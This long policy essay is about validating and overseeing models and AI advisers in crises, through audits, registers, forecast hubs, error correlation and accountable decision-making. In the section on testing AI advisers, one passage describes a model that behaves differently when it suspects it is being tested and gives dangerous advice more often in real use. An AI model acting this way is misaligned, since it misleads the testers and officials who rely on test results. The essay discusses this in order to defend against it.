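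The Independent Office for Police Conduct announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation is still open.

West Midlands Police blocked all access to Copilot, according to LBC. The inspectorate's final report instead recommended that members of safety panels declare any use of AI and that a person always verify AI-generated material (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026). Declaring AI use would have warned the panel about the West Ham claim, but not about the number of Dutch officers. Requiring a source the reader can check for every factual claim would have exposed both.

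### How far the experiments apply to officials

Most experiments use short tasks with a known right answer. About 85 per cent of the results in the 2024 analysis came from tasks where people chose from fixed options. A minister deciding whether to close schools has no known right answer to compare the decision with, so nobody can calculate the minister's uptake or resistance. Ministers also usually receive advice through several layers of staff, as the Birmingham panel did, while participants normally know which advice comes from a machine. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the analyst who first reads the AI's answer than about the minister who reads the analyst's summary.

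Responsibility for a decision could make people more or less likely to follow wrong AI advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held to account. An official who expects a public inquiry may check the advice more carefully, or may follow it because departing from it would be harder to defend.

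The findings apply more directly to emergency managers who make many similar decisions, such as which river alerts to pass on. Their agencies could measure reliance in exercises, but would need to plant errors in the advice. At the rates in the worked example, an exercise with 50 decisions would include only about four in which the official was right and the adviser wrong, far too few to estimate resistance. Planting 30 or 40 errors over several exercises would give a usable estimate, though probably one that is too high, because people who encounter frequent errors learn to look for them. Laws that require human oversight of AI assume that the overseer will catch some of its mistakes. An agency that finds almost no resistance even in these exercises should not count on its officials to do so in a real emergency.

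## Independent testing and open documentation

Officials often miss an adviser's errors during an emergency, which is a good reason to look for them beforehand. In the 1970s, the US Congress tried to do this for an energy model. It ordered the government to publish how the model worked and appointed outsiders to audit the agency responsible.

### The Project Independence model

In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States. President Nixon responded with Project Independence, a plan to end the country's reliance on imported oil, and in 1974 the new Federal Energy Administration hurriedly built a model to compare the options. The model estimated how much energy Americans would produce and use, and at what prices, in 1977, 1980 and 1985. Analysts ran it for oil prices from $4 to $15 a barrel, with and without extra efforts to raise production and save energy.

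Expert task forces first estimated how much oil, gas, coal and other fuels each region could produce at different prices. A statistical model then used past data to estimate energy demand at an assumed price, and another program calculated the cheapest way to produce, process and deliver that much energy. If the resulting supply price differed from the assumed price, the program adjusted the assumption and repeated both calculations until the two prices nearly matched.

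The answer depended heavily on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which demand changes when the price rises by 1 per cent. For a single fuel, the adjustment works like this:

new demand = old demand × (new price ÷ old price)^elasticity

If the price rises from $7 to $11, demand falls by about 9 per cent with an elasticity of −0.2 and by about 20 per cent with an elasticity of −0.5.

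In 1976 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, praised the model's framework but found serious problems in its estimates of demand and supply. According to GAO's *Review Of The 1974 Project Independence Evaluation System*, some elasticities were obviously wrong. One implied that households would use less natural gas when oil became more expensive, although gas is a substitute for oil. Reviewers at MIT traced this to the data, which came from the late 1950s and the 1960s. Many areas had no gas pipeline then, and gas use jumped when one arrived, regardless of price. Federal Energy Administration staff had also lowered some elasticities by hand because they looked too high. GAO thought these corrections cast doubt on all the other elasticities, even those that looked plausible.

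The oil and gas supply estimates came from a model built by the National Petroleum Council, an oil industry advisory group. Analysts had to enter how fast drilling would grow and how much oil or gas each foot of drilling would find. The oil task force's own tests showed that reasonable changes to finding rates or financing costs could alter production by 10 to 40 per cent. The MIT group, whose comments GAO reported without assessing them, criticized the gas analysis more harshly, calling it "a classic example of using a complicated program to assume certain results." The analysts had assumed that drilling would grow by 5 per cent a year, though it had recently grown four times as fast, so production from gas-only fields rose by just 1 per cent when the assumed price rose by 60 per cent.

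GAO could not run the model itself because different parts ran on computers around the country, staff changed some figures by hand between steps, and the agency had documented little of this. GAO could therefore list the faults but not work out how much they had changed the results. A congressional committee had requested the review in November 1974 and hoped to have it by the end of the following February, but GAO published it in April 1976, when the agency was already using a revised model.

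### Congress's remedy

In August 1976 Congress gave the agency 18 days to hand over full documentation of the model's structure and parameters, and until January to explain how to operate it. The provision, still in the US Code as *Project Independence Evaluation System documentation; access to model by Congress and public* (2021), also required the agency to give congressional committees access to the model. Any member of the public could run it on the agency's computer for a reasonable fee.

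The same law created the Professional Audit Review Team, with members from GAO, the Census Bureau and four other bodies outside the energy agency. The team first examined the office that ran the model and found that it effectively worked as part of the president's energy policy staff. In October 1977 a more independent agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), took over.

The Professional Audit Review Team's *Activities Of The Energy Information Administration* (1979) describes a clear improvement. The team found no sign of political influence in a sample of EIA's analyses, and EIA kept a public record of who had requested each analysis and what assumptions it rested on. EIA also required five documents for every model, from a short summary for lay readers to a detailed operating guide. It paid outside laboratories to develop ways of testing models.

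The Energy Information Administration (EIA) had not tried to validate its models, partly because most of its forecasts were for years after 1980. No one was working on a way for outsiders to run the models on the Department of Energy's computer. Instead, EIA ran them on request and hoped to distribute copies through a national laboratory. In October 1979 Wood and Mason, in *Recommendations Concerning Energy Information Model Documentation, Public Access, and Evaluation*, were still urging EIA to write simple rules for public access. They thought documentation stayed poor mainly because modellers and their supervisors did not consider who would need it, such as operators who need instructions or critics who need to know the assumptions.

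EIA's checks later became less frequent. The Professional Audit Review Team's *Performance Evaluation* (1982) described large cuts to EIA's budget and staff. By the team's *Performance Evaluation* (1986), the number of quality audits depended on available staff rather than on need. The team's *Performance Evaluation* (1988) found that EIA had cut its budget for quality-control contracts by 25 per cent and stretched a five-year review cycle to eight years. EIA also had no formal system to ensure that its offices carried out the auditors' recommendations. If analysts revise a model once a year, auditors on an eight-year cycle see only one version in eight.

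EIA audited no models in 1993 or 1994. It had a fairly good reason, because its quality staff and outside experts were reviewing a new national energy model while colleagues built it. In 1995 it completed at least part of an audit on each of five models. That December, Congress ended the mandate of the Professional Audit Review Team, whose last report, *Performance Evaluation of the Energy Information Administration* (1996), warned that budget cuts might lead to fewer model audits and expert reviews.

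The team's reports are good evidence that outside scrutiny made EIA more independent and improved the documentation of its models, but they do not show that its forecasts became more accurate. EIA paid for quality checks out of the same budget as its statistics and forecasts, and its customers would have noticed a missing forecast much sooner than a missing audit.

### Britain after the rail franchise

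In October 2012 the British government cancelled the competition for the InterCity West Coast rail franchise after finding mistakes in its own calculations. Officials had to decide how large a loan each bidder's owners should promise in case the business did badly. They used a tool built for another purpose and wrongly treated its figures as including inflation. This made the loans too small, because at 3 per cent inflation a need for £100 million at today's prices grows to about £156 million in fifteen years.

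Nick Macpherson, the most senior civil servant at the Treasury, then reviewed the models used across government. He reported in *Review of quality assurance* (March 2013) that the review had first identified "business critical" models, those in which an error could do serious financial, legal or other harm. He recommended that each have one senior owner, who would confirm that people using the results understood the model's limitations. If there was no time for proper checks, officials should say so openly. He also recommended that departments publish lists of their models, as the Ministry of Defence did in *Business critical models* (2014).

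The detailed rules are in the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), a new edition of guidance first published in 2015. A commissioner sets the question, and an analyst does the work and keeps a log of each assumption, its likely effect, the reason for it and who approved it. An assurer independent of the analyst then checks the work. Riskier work, such as a new method or a decision that rests on a single model, needs more checking.

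The assurer has to check both that the calculation is correct and that it suits its purpose. The guidance calls the second check "validation", which here means more than testing a model against new data. The rail tool could have passed the first check and failed the second.

Departments have followed these rules unevenly. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted 962 business-critical models on departments' registers but found six definitions of the term. Only nine of the 17 departments surveyed had published a register, and the public could find no information about 45 of the 75 models the auditors sampled. The British rules cover far more models than Congress's law did, but departments mostly check their own models, and an "independent" assurer may work on another team in the same department.

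### Rules for banks

US bank supervisors issued similar guidance in April 2011. They expected each bank to keep an inventory of its models and to have each model validated by people who neither built nor used it. Validators were to examine the model's theory and data, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. If a vendor kept its code secret, the bank was to rely more on testing the outputs.

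The supervisors called their aim "effective challenge". It required critics who understood the model, had no stake in its approval and had enough influence to get it changed. During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, the Pirbright experts knew the disease very well but lacked that influence.

Banks also have an advantage over governments facing a crisis, because they can compare many of their predictions with results. If a model predicts that losses will exceed a certain amount on one trading day in a hundred, the bank should expect two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. If there are ten, the model almost certainly underestimates the risk of large losses.

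On 17 April 2026 the supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also rescinded several related documents, including one on credit scoring. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still covers validation, including validation of vendors' products, as Reg Report notes in *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

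However, the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, according to RiskTemplate's *OCC Bulletin 2011-12 and SR 11-7 Are Officially Rescinded* (2026). The supervisors have promised separate guidance on these systems. Until they publish it, a bank can apply the old principles to a language model, but the new guidance does not cover how to do so.

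### Varying the assumptions together

When a government has few past crises to compare a model with, it has more need to know which assumptions drive the model's results. In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (2020), Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues urged modellers to vary all their uncertain inputs together. They also asked modellers to keep models no more complex than necessary, be open about the purposes and interests behind them, avoid false precision and admit what they do not know.

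Testing a model by varying one input at a time can miss dangers that arise when several inputs change together. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 beds expects 100 patients a day, each staying eight days, so it needs 800 beds. If either admissions or the length of stay is 20 per cent higher than expected, it needs 960 beds and can still cope. If both are, it needs 1,152 beds, which is more than it has.

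This kind of analysis takes time. Nineteen inputs with two values each have more than 500,000 combinations. Researchers can test a sample, but the CovidSim study still took 3,000 runs for each scenario and appeared long after ministers had made their decision. A team that must report the next morning could at least vary the three or four inputs it trusts least. It would still have to judge how widely to vary them, and varying them would not reveal a mechanism that the model leaves out.

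The advice to keep models simple is also hard to apply to detailed questions. Readers could roughly check by hand Report 9's estimate of how many people would die if no measures were taken, but comparing school closures with household quarantine required a model that included schools and households.

Admitting ignorance is risky too, because opponents of any action can use it as an excuse for delay. Modellers can reduce that risk by also stating which option looks better across the whole plausible range.

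### Registers and owners for AI advisers

A useful register of a government's AI would list uses rather than products, because officials might use the same language model to shorten a press release and to estimate demand for hospital beds. For each use, it would record the question, the version of the model, the documents and instructions the model receives, and the decisions that depend on its answers. Staff will keep finding new uses, so a department also needs a rule for those not yet on the register, such as a ban on putting unchecked answers into official advice.

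Naming an owner for an AI adviser is easier and could help immediately. Someone responsible for tracking AI use at West Midlands Police would have been better placed than its chief constable to tell MPs about Copilot. An owner can limit the tasks staff use the adviser for, demand notice of updates and withdraw it after poor test results, even though they cannot change the vendor's model.

### Testing an AI adviser

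Many vendors keep their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) secret. Validators can test a model's answers without the weights, much as banks test vendors' models without seeing the code. A copy of the weights is still useful because it lets an agency keep running the exact version it tested.

Validators of a language model especially need to know what text it was trained on. A model may correctly "forecast" the 2014 Ebola epidemic because its training data included accounts of how the epidemic ended. A test on a well-known crisis can therefore validate the model only if the training data stop before that crisis. Validators can also use events more recent than the training data, or invent a crisis and have experts assess the model's advice.

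A simulation produces the same results whether or not an auditor runs it, but an AI model may behave differently if there are signs that it is being tested. For example, it might answer a tidy, invented question more cautiously than a hurried request from a real emergency centre.

Even a modest change in a model's behaviour between tests and real use could make test results misleading. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1 per cent of the cases it treats as possible tests and in 5 per cent of the others. If it treats 90 per cent of test cases and 10 per cent of real cases as possible tests, testers will find dangerous advice in about 1.4 per cent of cases, while officials will receive it in about 4.6 per cent. Agencies can reduce this gap by building tests from real requests and checking a sample of the advice officials receive.

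Sensitivity analysis also works differently for language models, because a question to one has no fixed list of inputs. An analyst can reword the question, change the order of the options, add an official's supposed preference or ask again. A recommendation to evacuate a town is stable if the system gives it in 19 of 20 versions, but if it does so in only 11, the wording may be determining the answer. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so a stable recommendation is not necessarily correct.

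These tests are inexpensive enough to repeat after every update. Vendors may change a model several times a year, so an eight-year review cycle would be far too slow. But a short test can miss a serious decline. Suppose an update doubles the share of wrong answers from 5 to 10 per cent. In a test of 100 questions, the agency should expect ten errors instead of five, a difference that could be due to chance. In a test of 1,000 questions, it should expect 100 errors instead of 50, which is very unlikely to be chance.

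Repeated testing partly conflicts with open documentation. If an agency publishes its test questions, they may end up in the next model's training data, and a good score will then mean little. The agency could publish its methods and results immediately but release the questions only after it has replaced them.

### Conditions for simulating people

Some AI systems simulate the people whom a policy will affect, as in the exercise on evacuating a graduation ceremony. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, propose three conditions for using large simulations of this kind:

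- Governments should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Past discrimination shaped the data, so a model can match the data well and still turn an old injustice into an apparent finding.
- The people whom a simulation represents should help choose its scenarios, assumptions and measures of success, and should be able to challenge how officials interpret the results.
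- The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, chose the scenarios and checked the model. Whoever commissions it should not control its validation, and people harmed by its use should have a formal way to contest it.

Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish reports on how they built and tested each simulation, and to update those reports with the simulation's later successes and failures. Wood and Mason's complaint about documentation applies here because affected residents need a plain account of the assumptions, and validators need the technical details.

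Community members could find errors that technical reviewers miss. The graduation simulation left out families, and a few conversations with students or their parents might have revealed this before the ceremony. But people can be wrong about what they would do in a fire, so when a simulation conflicts with what a community reports, both should be investigated. Luo and colleagues go too far when they treat any such conflict as a failure of the model.

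They also warn that a simulation which helps planners move a crowd to safety could help an attacker trap it. Publishing such a model in full would be unwise. An agency could publish the model's purpose, its main assumptions and the validators' conclusions, and give the full model only to independent validators and representatives of the people it simulates. The agency would have to arrange this between emergencies, because there will be no time to recruit validators or consult residents once a flood is rising.

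## Several independent models, scored against events

An auditor who tests a model before an emergency can use only old or invented cases. Once the emergency begins, a government can also collect forecasts from several teams and compare each one with what happens. Officials immediately get a combined forecast and, after a few months, evidence of which teams to trust.

### How a forecast hub works

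The best-known example is the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started in April 2020 and ran with the CDC. More than 90 research groups contributed. Each week they submitted forecasts of deaths in each state for the next four weeks, in a common file format. Teams attached probabilities to their forecasts. If a team saw a 5 per cent chance of fewer than 100 deaths and a 5 per cent chance of more than 300, its 90 per cent interval was 100 to 300.

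The hub at first formed its ensemble by averaging the teams' figures, but within months it switched to the median, which one extreme forecast cannot distort. If three teams put the top of the interval at 300, 450 and 9,000, the average is 3,250 and the median is 450.

When the real figures arrived, anyone could score each team and the ensemble. For a single interval the score is

score = width of the interval + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the outcome misses it

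Here α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval. For a 90 per cent interval α is 0.1, so each death by which the actual count falls outside the interval adds 20 points to the score. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if 250 people die | Score if 400 people die |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 300 | 200 | 200 + 20 × 100 = 2,200 |
| 50 to 450 | 400 | 400 |

The narrow forecast gets the better score if it is right and a much worse one if it is wrong. The rule also rewards teams for reporting what they believe. Raising the top of an interval by one death always adds 1 point to the penalty, but saves 20 if the outcome is higher. This improves the expected score only while the chance of a higher outcome is above 5 per cent, so a team does best by putting the top where it believes that chance is exactly 5 per cent. The hub applied the same idea to several intervals at once.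 Nobody could score SPI-M-O's 2021 ranges this way, because the committee had not said how likely the outcome was to fall inside them.

### Where the ensemble did well and where it failed

In a 2022 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Estee Cramer and colleagues compared 27 models' forecasts of deaths with a simple baseline in which the coming weeks looked like the last one. A third of the models did no better than the baseline. Individual models did well in some months and states and badly in others. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate.

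Forecasts of cases were less reliable than forecasts of deaths, which are easier to make because deaths mostly follow from infections that have already happened. Velma Lopez and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles again did better than other approaches. But when cases were rising in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, intervals that should have contained 95 per cent of the real figures sometimes contained fewer than half.

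The ensemble probably failed in those weeks because most of its forecasts were wrong in the same way, and a median cannot correct an error that most forecasts share. They were based on much the same recent case reports, which gave little sign that growth was about to speed up. Shared errors also limit what the hub's millions of forecasts can prove, because if Omicron reaches fifty states in the same month, fifty forecasts that miss it are closer to one failure than to fifty.

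### How SPI-M-O reached a consensus

Britain's SPI-M-O also combined several groups' work, but it relied more on argument. Members challenged one another's assumptions so routinely that "tell me why I'm wrong" became committee jargon, according to Medley. He considers it essential that all the groups had the same data.

In the first months, the committee issued two-week forecasts. From September 2020 it produced three- to six-week projections, which assumed that transmission would continue at its current rate. Medley writes that these were generally reliable, but he gives no scores.

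*Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025), the second volume of the Covid-19 Inquiry's report on government decisions, concludes that the consensus approach was effective on balance. Medley told the Inquiry that it delayed advice by two days at most. Such a delay matters in an epidemic that doubles every five days, because infections grow by about a third in two days, but Hallett thought it was justified. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer for England, gave the best argument for the approach. He said that if ministers had received a range of opinions, they would have asked which one to listen to, and a single person's view would have decided the matter.

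Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who took part in SPI-M-O, thought the system paid too little attention to minority views and so gave ministers too few options. SAGE's minutes omitted dissenting opinions. They sometimes recorded how confident the group was, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, conceded that they should have done so from the beginning. Hallett wants future minutes to include the level of confidence and explain what causes the uncertainty. She rejects recording every opinion because it would be too slow.

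A hub could preserve dissent without slowing the committee. Suppose four groups expect a peak of 1,000 hospital admissions a day and a fifth expects 4,000. A minister who reads "about 1,000" would not learn of the fifth group's forecast. A hub would publish all five forecasts next to the median, and later scores would show whether the fifth group tends to be right when it disagrees. The groups would have to submit their forecasts before they met, because discussion makes opinions converge and agreement then looks like stronger evidence than it is.

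### The South African consortium

SPI-M-O's groups also used similar methods. Streicher and colleagues point out that its published projections for December 2021 came from two models, both mechanistic, meaning that they represent how infection spreads. They recommend adding descriptive models, which instead extend current trends or borrow the course of a similar outbreak elsewhere. Descriptive models respond quickly to new data, so they suit short-term forecasts, but they are usually less useful for estimating the effect of a new policy.

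Streicher and colleagues' main example is the South African COVID-19 Modelling Consortium, which had far less money than its British counterparts. Its first short-term forecasts were inaccurate. In the second wave it decided not to publish model-based projections and instead developed measures to detect and track the wave. By the third wave it was using mechanistic models for longer-term forecasts and descriptive ones for the short term, and checking them against each other. They say it performed much better than SAGE in the Omicron wave, when South Africa kept its existing restrictions, and they credit its mixture of methods.

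The evidence for that claim is thin. The paper contains no scored comparison of the two groups, and the groups forecast different epidemics in different countries. It does report a forecast Streicher published on 19 December 2021. He took the peak in recorded deaths in Gauteng, South Africa's most densely populated province, and multiplied it by 2.4 to allow for unrecorded deaths. This gave a worst case of 350 deaths a day for the United Kingdom, or about 295 for England. The actual peak in England was 202, so his figure was much closer than SPI-M-O's lowest projection of 600.

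The paper reports a single success, chosen after the outcome was known. A hub would have recorded the misses as well. Still, South Africa had already been through an Omicron wave, and a rough calculation from its data would have shown ministers that 600 deaths a day was not a safe minimum. SAGE mentioned early signs of shorter hospital stays in South Africa but said it was unknown whether Britain would see the same.

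### Finding other experts

Leon Danon of the University of Bristol, a member of SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry that modellers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the committee, and that this made its advice less robust. Modellers had similarly dominated the 2001 foot-and-mouth advisory group. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, acknowledged a tendency to appoint people who were already known.

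Hallett recommends that the Government Office for Science keep a register of experts for many kinds of emergency and refresh it through open calls for applications. The UK Government (2026) replied on 25 March that the office already has a register and will improve how it selects experts during 2026. The government described open calls only as a longer-term ambition, because officials might have to assess a very large number of applications.

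Whitty reasonably warned that a group with every relevant perspective would be "impossibly large" and would leave its members less time to debate the science. A hub avoids part of this problem because a team can submit forecasts without a seat on the committee. Good scores then give officials a reason to invite people they had never heard of.

### The missing link with the economy

SAGE used models of the epidemic, while the Bank of England and the Office for Budget Responsibility used models of the economy. According to the Economics Observatory, a website where academic economists discuss policy, nobody in government used a model that combined the two. This was a large gap, and more epidemiologists would not have filled it.

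An epidemic and the economy affect each other. Suppose a lockdown cuts consumer spending by 20 per cent, but without one infections rise until frightened people cut their own spending by 15 per cent. An economic model that leaves out this fear estimates that the lockdown reduces spending by 20 per cent, when the real difference is 5 percentage points. An epidemic model that leaves it out projects too many infections without a lockdown. Ten separate epidemic models could all contain the same error and still agree closely.

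According to SAGE's minutes, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, was overseeing work on economic harms. In November 2020 she told MPs that the Treasury had not done such an analysis, which was difficult and needed expertise it lacked. She later argued that models combining the epidemic and the economy depended too much on their assumptions and would have been wrong. The Economics Observatory's economists reply that officials still had to reason about how the two would interact, and that unwritten reasoning is also a model, with assumptions that are harder to check. They think even a crude combined model could have prevented mistakes such as Eat Out to Help Out, the 2020 subsidy for restaurant meals, which encouraged people to mix.

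The Treasury should have written its assumptions down. It is less certain that a combined model would have changed the decisions, because a model that sensitive might have supported either side. Hallett thinks a combined model would be valuable and wants the government to develop the capability, but did not make this a formal recommendation in the chapter on scientific advice. The UK Government says it has passed findings of this kind to policy teams for consideration.

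### Ten AI advisers that make the same mistakes

An agency can put a question to ten AI models in a few minutes, which is far cheaper than paying ten research groups. The benefit depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose all the models are equally good and σ² is the error variance of each, meaning its average squared error if it is not consistently too high or too low. The error variance of the average of n models is

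σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

With ten models, the variance of the average's error is 0.10σ² if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.64σ² if ρ = 0.6. A typical error is the square root of the variance, so if each model alone is typically wrong by 100 hospital beds, the average of ten is wrong by about 32 beds with uncorrelated errors and 80 with ρ = 0.6. Adding more models at that correlation hardly helps, since even a thousand would still be wrong by about 77 beds. Two models with a correlation of only 0.2 would do slightly better than the ten correlated models, at 0.60σ². This is the best argument for mixing methods, as the South African consortium did.

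*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. The 60 per cent is a rate of matching answers, not a value of ρ, so it should not be used in the formula.

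Another of their tests comes closer. Twenty models rated how well résumés suited various jobs, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. The real figure may be somewhat lower, because the researchers measured errors against ratings they had made by hand, and anything odd in those ratings would look like an error shared by every model. If 0.65 is right and also holds for crisis questions, averaging ten models would cut the error variance only to about 0.69σ².

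Buying models from different companies reduces shared mistakes only a little. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. An agency that picks the ten most accurate models may therefore end up with ten that make similar mistakes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested AI models on legal questions, shows how shared errors can defeat a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent, but the vote could not identify which. The paper attributes the vote's weaker result to the shared errors. Weaker models probably lowered it too,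 which is a reason to score advisers individually before combining them.

Agencies also need to be careful about how they produce those scores. Some developers use one language model to mark another's answers, which introduces a bias that scoring against events avoids. Kim and colleagues found that the judging model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

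### AI forecasters against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has scored forecasts by AI systems, or bots, against events since 2024. It publishes questions about the near future, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and the bots give probabilities before the answers are known. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. It then combines the leading bots' forecasts into one team forecast and the professionals' into another, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

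The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
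| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between the teams nearly closed within a year. The summer difference could easily be due to chance, though this does not prove that the teams are equally good. In spring, when the teams had 99 questions in common, the 95 per cent interval for the score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Halving its width would take about 400 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports similar evidence from a separate benchmark, which compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

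Here too, the largest teams did worse than small ones. In summer, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well and somewhat better than the top bot alone, while teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. An agency would do better to combine a few AI forecasters with good records than to poll every model it can find.

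These results justify including AI forecasts in any future hub. They do not show how well the bots would forecast in the first weeks of a new epidemic, when there is little news to search and past patterns may mislead. The American ensemble also had a good average record, but it failed when cases began to climb.

### Which crisis questions come up often enough

A hub can build a useful record only on questions that recur and have answers people can observe.

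| Question | Chances to score a forecast |
|---|---|
| Where will the hurricane be in three days? | Every six hours during a storm |
| How high will the river be tomorrow? | Daily |
| How much electricity will the country need tomorrow? | Daily |
| How many patients will hospitals admit next week? | Weekly, in each region |
| When will cases start to surge? | A few times in an epidemic |
| How deadly is a new virus? | Once for each virus |
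| How many infections would closing schools prevent? | Never directly |

An AI adviser could earn trust on the first four questions within a season or two. Success on those questions would be only weak evidence that it can be trusted on the others, which include some of the hardest decisions ministers face.

Conditional forecasts can narrow this gap a little. Before deciding on school closures, a minister could ask every team how many patients hospitals will admit in three weeks' time if schools close and how many if they stay open. After the decision, the hub can score the forecasts for the chosen option. The hub still cannot test the difference between the two forecasts, which is what the minister most needs to know. But a team that repeatedly misjudges admissions after closures probably misjudges what closures achieve. Comparing regions that make different choices in the same month would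 provide more evidence, but the regions may differ in other ways, since governments tend to close schools where the outbreak is worst.

The teams and scoring rules need to be in place before a crisis. The CDC has run forecasting challenges for seasonal flu since 2013, which gave some American groups years of practice before COVID-19. A flu hub that accepts AI forecasts every winter would show which systems give well-calibrated prediction intervals in an ordinary season, and officials would have at least that record when the next epidemic began.

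## Who decides, and how a system can be overruled or stopped

A minister can use forecasting records to judge which team to believe, but somebody still has to decide what to do and be able to refuse the advice. British officials like to say that advisers advise and ministers decide. In *Science and policy in extremis* (2021), Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, traces the phrase to Margaret Thatcher in 1989 and examines SAGE's published papers to see whether its members followed that rule in early 2020.

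### "Following the science"

Birch calls advice "normatively light" if it sets out what each option would do and leaves the choice open, and "normatively heavy" if it recommends an option. Even light advice involves some judgement about values, because somebody chooses which options to model.

Ferguson told MPs in March 2020 that SAGE did not recommend policy. That was mostly true in late February, when a SAGE paper called the choice between starting with strict or mild measures "a political decision". But the 5 March minutes recorded that "the science supports" isolating patients and their families. A paper discussed on 10 March said that using only some of the available measures "would be ideal". On 16 March SPI-M-O agreed that the government should add general distancing and school closures as soon as practical, and two days later SAGE advised closing schools nationally.

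Phrases like "the science supports" hide what Birch calls a mixed judgement, which depends on both facts and values, such as whether overwhelmed hospitals are worse than months of closed schools. If advisers settle that question and the minister then claims to have followed the science, nobody is accountable for the decision, because voters cannot remove the advisers and the minister has explained only whose advice he or she trusted.

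Birch still defends heavy advice in a grave emergency, on three conditions. The advisers must have good reason to think one action is the best way to avert a catastrophe. Ministers must be unlikely to take that action if they receive only a neutral list of options. The catastrophe must be bad enough to outweigh the usual duty to keep decisions accountable. Birch thinks the advice of 16 to 18 March met these conditions but the advice of 5 March did not, because SAGE had considered too few options. It had assumed no vaccine would arrive in time and restrictions could last 13 to 17 weeks at most, so strict measures seemed only to postpone the disaster until autumn. Other assumptions were too hopeful, including that surveillance would give 9 to 11 weeks' warning of the peak.

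The advisers on 5 March presumably thought they met the conditions for this exception too, which is its weakness. Advisers in a hurry will struggle to notice an option missing from their own list. They could at least send the rejected options and their reasons along with the recommendation, so that a minister or a rival expert could object.

A language model will readily recommend a policy. If an official asks whether to close the schools, its answer will depend on a weighting of lost schooling against infections that nobody chose. Officials can instead ask what each option would probably lead to. Birch's exception, which lets scientific advisers recommend policies in a grave emergency, should not extend to AI advisers. MPs and a public inquiry could question Ferguson for hours about his advice, and nobody can hold a language model to account in that way. An official who wants to pass on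 a model's recommendation should have to defend it as his or her own.

### The ash cloud of 2010

A rule can settle a decision before anyone looks at a model's output. When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in April 2010, Britain's Met Office used a dispersion model to forecast where the ash would go. Such a model calculates the concentration of ash in each part of the sky. But regulators were following international guidance that aircraft should avoid all ash, so their decision didn't depend on whether the concentration was high or low.

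Large parts of Europe's airspace closed between 15 and 23 April. According to a University of Reading (2021) case study, the closures led to 100,000 cancelled flights and affected more than 10 million people, and an early estimate put airline losses at £130 million a day.

The amount of airspace closed depended heavily on how much ash the rule allowed. Suppose the air near a volcano contains 16 milligrams of ash per cubic metre, and the concentration halves every 200 kilometres. It falls to 4 milligrams after 400 kilometres and to about 0.016 after 2,000. A ban on any ash would close all 2,000 kilometres, while a limit of 4 milligrams would close only the first 400.

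The UK Civil Aviation Authority maintains that the guidance left it no alternative until it could show that flying through thin ash was safe. According to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers (2010), it agreed a first limit of 2 milligrams with engine manufacturers in April. From 17 May the no-fly limit was 4 milligrams. *COV6 Ash Forum Summary*, a record of a discussion among specialists, attributes the relaxation to both monitoring flights and pressure from airlines. FlightGlobal reported that each airline also had to assess the risk to its own fleet.

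The arrangement had its first test in May 2011, when another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *A history of ash and aviation* reports that the disruption lasted only a few days and that far fewer people in Britain noticed it. The eruption was also different, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the new rules.

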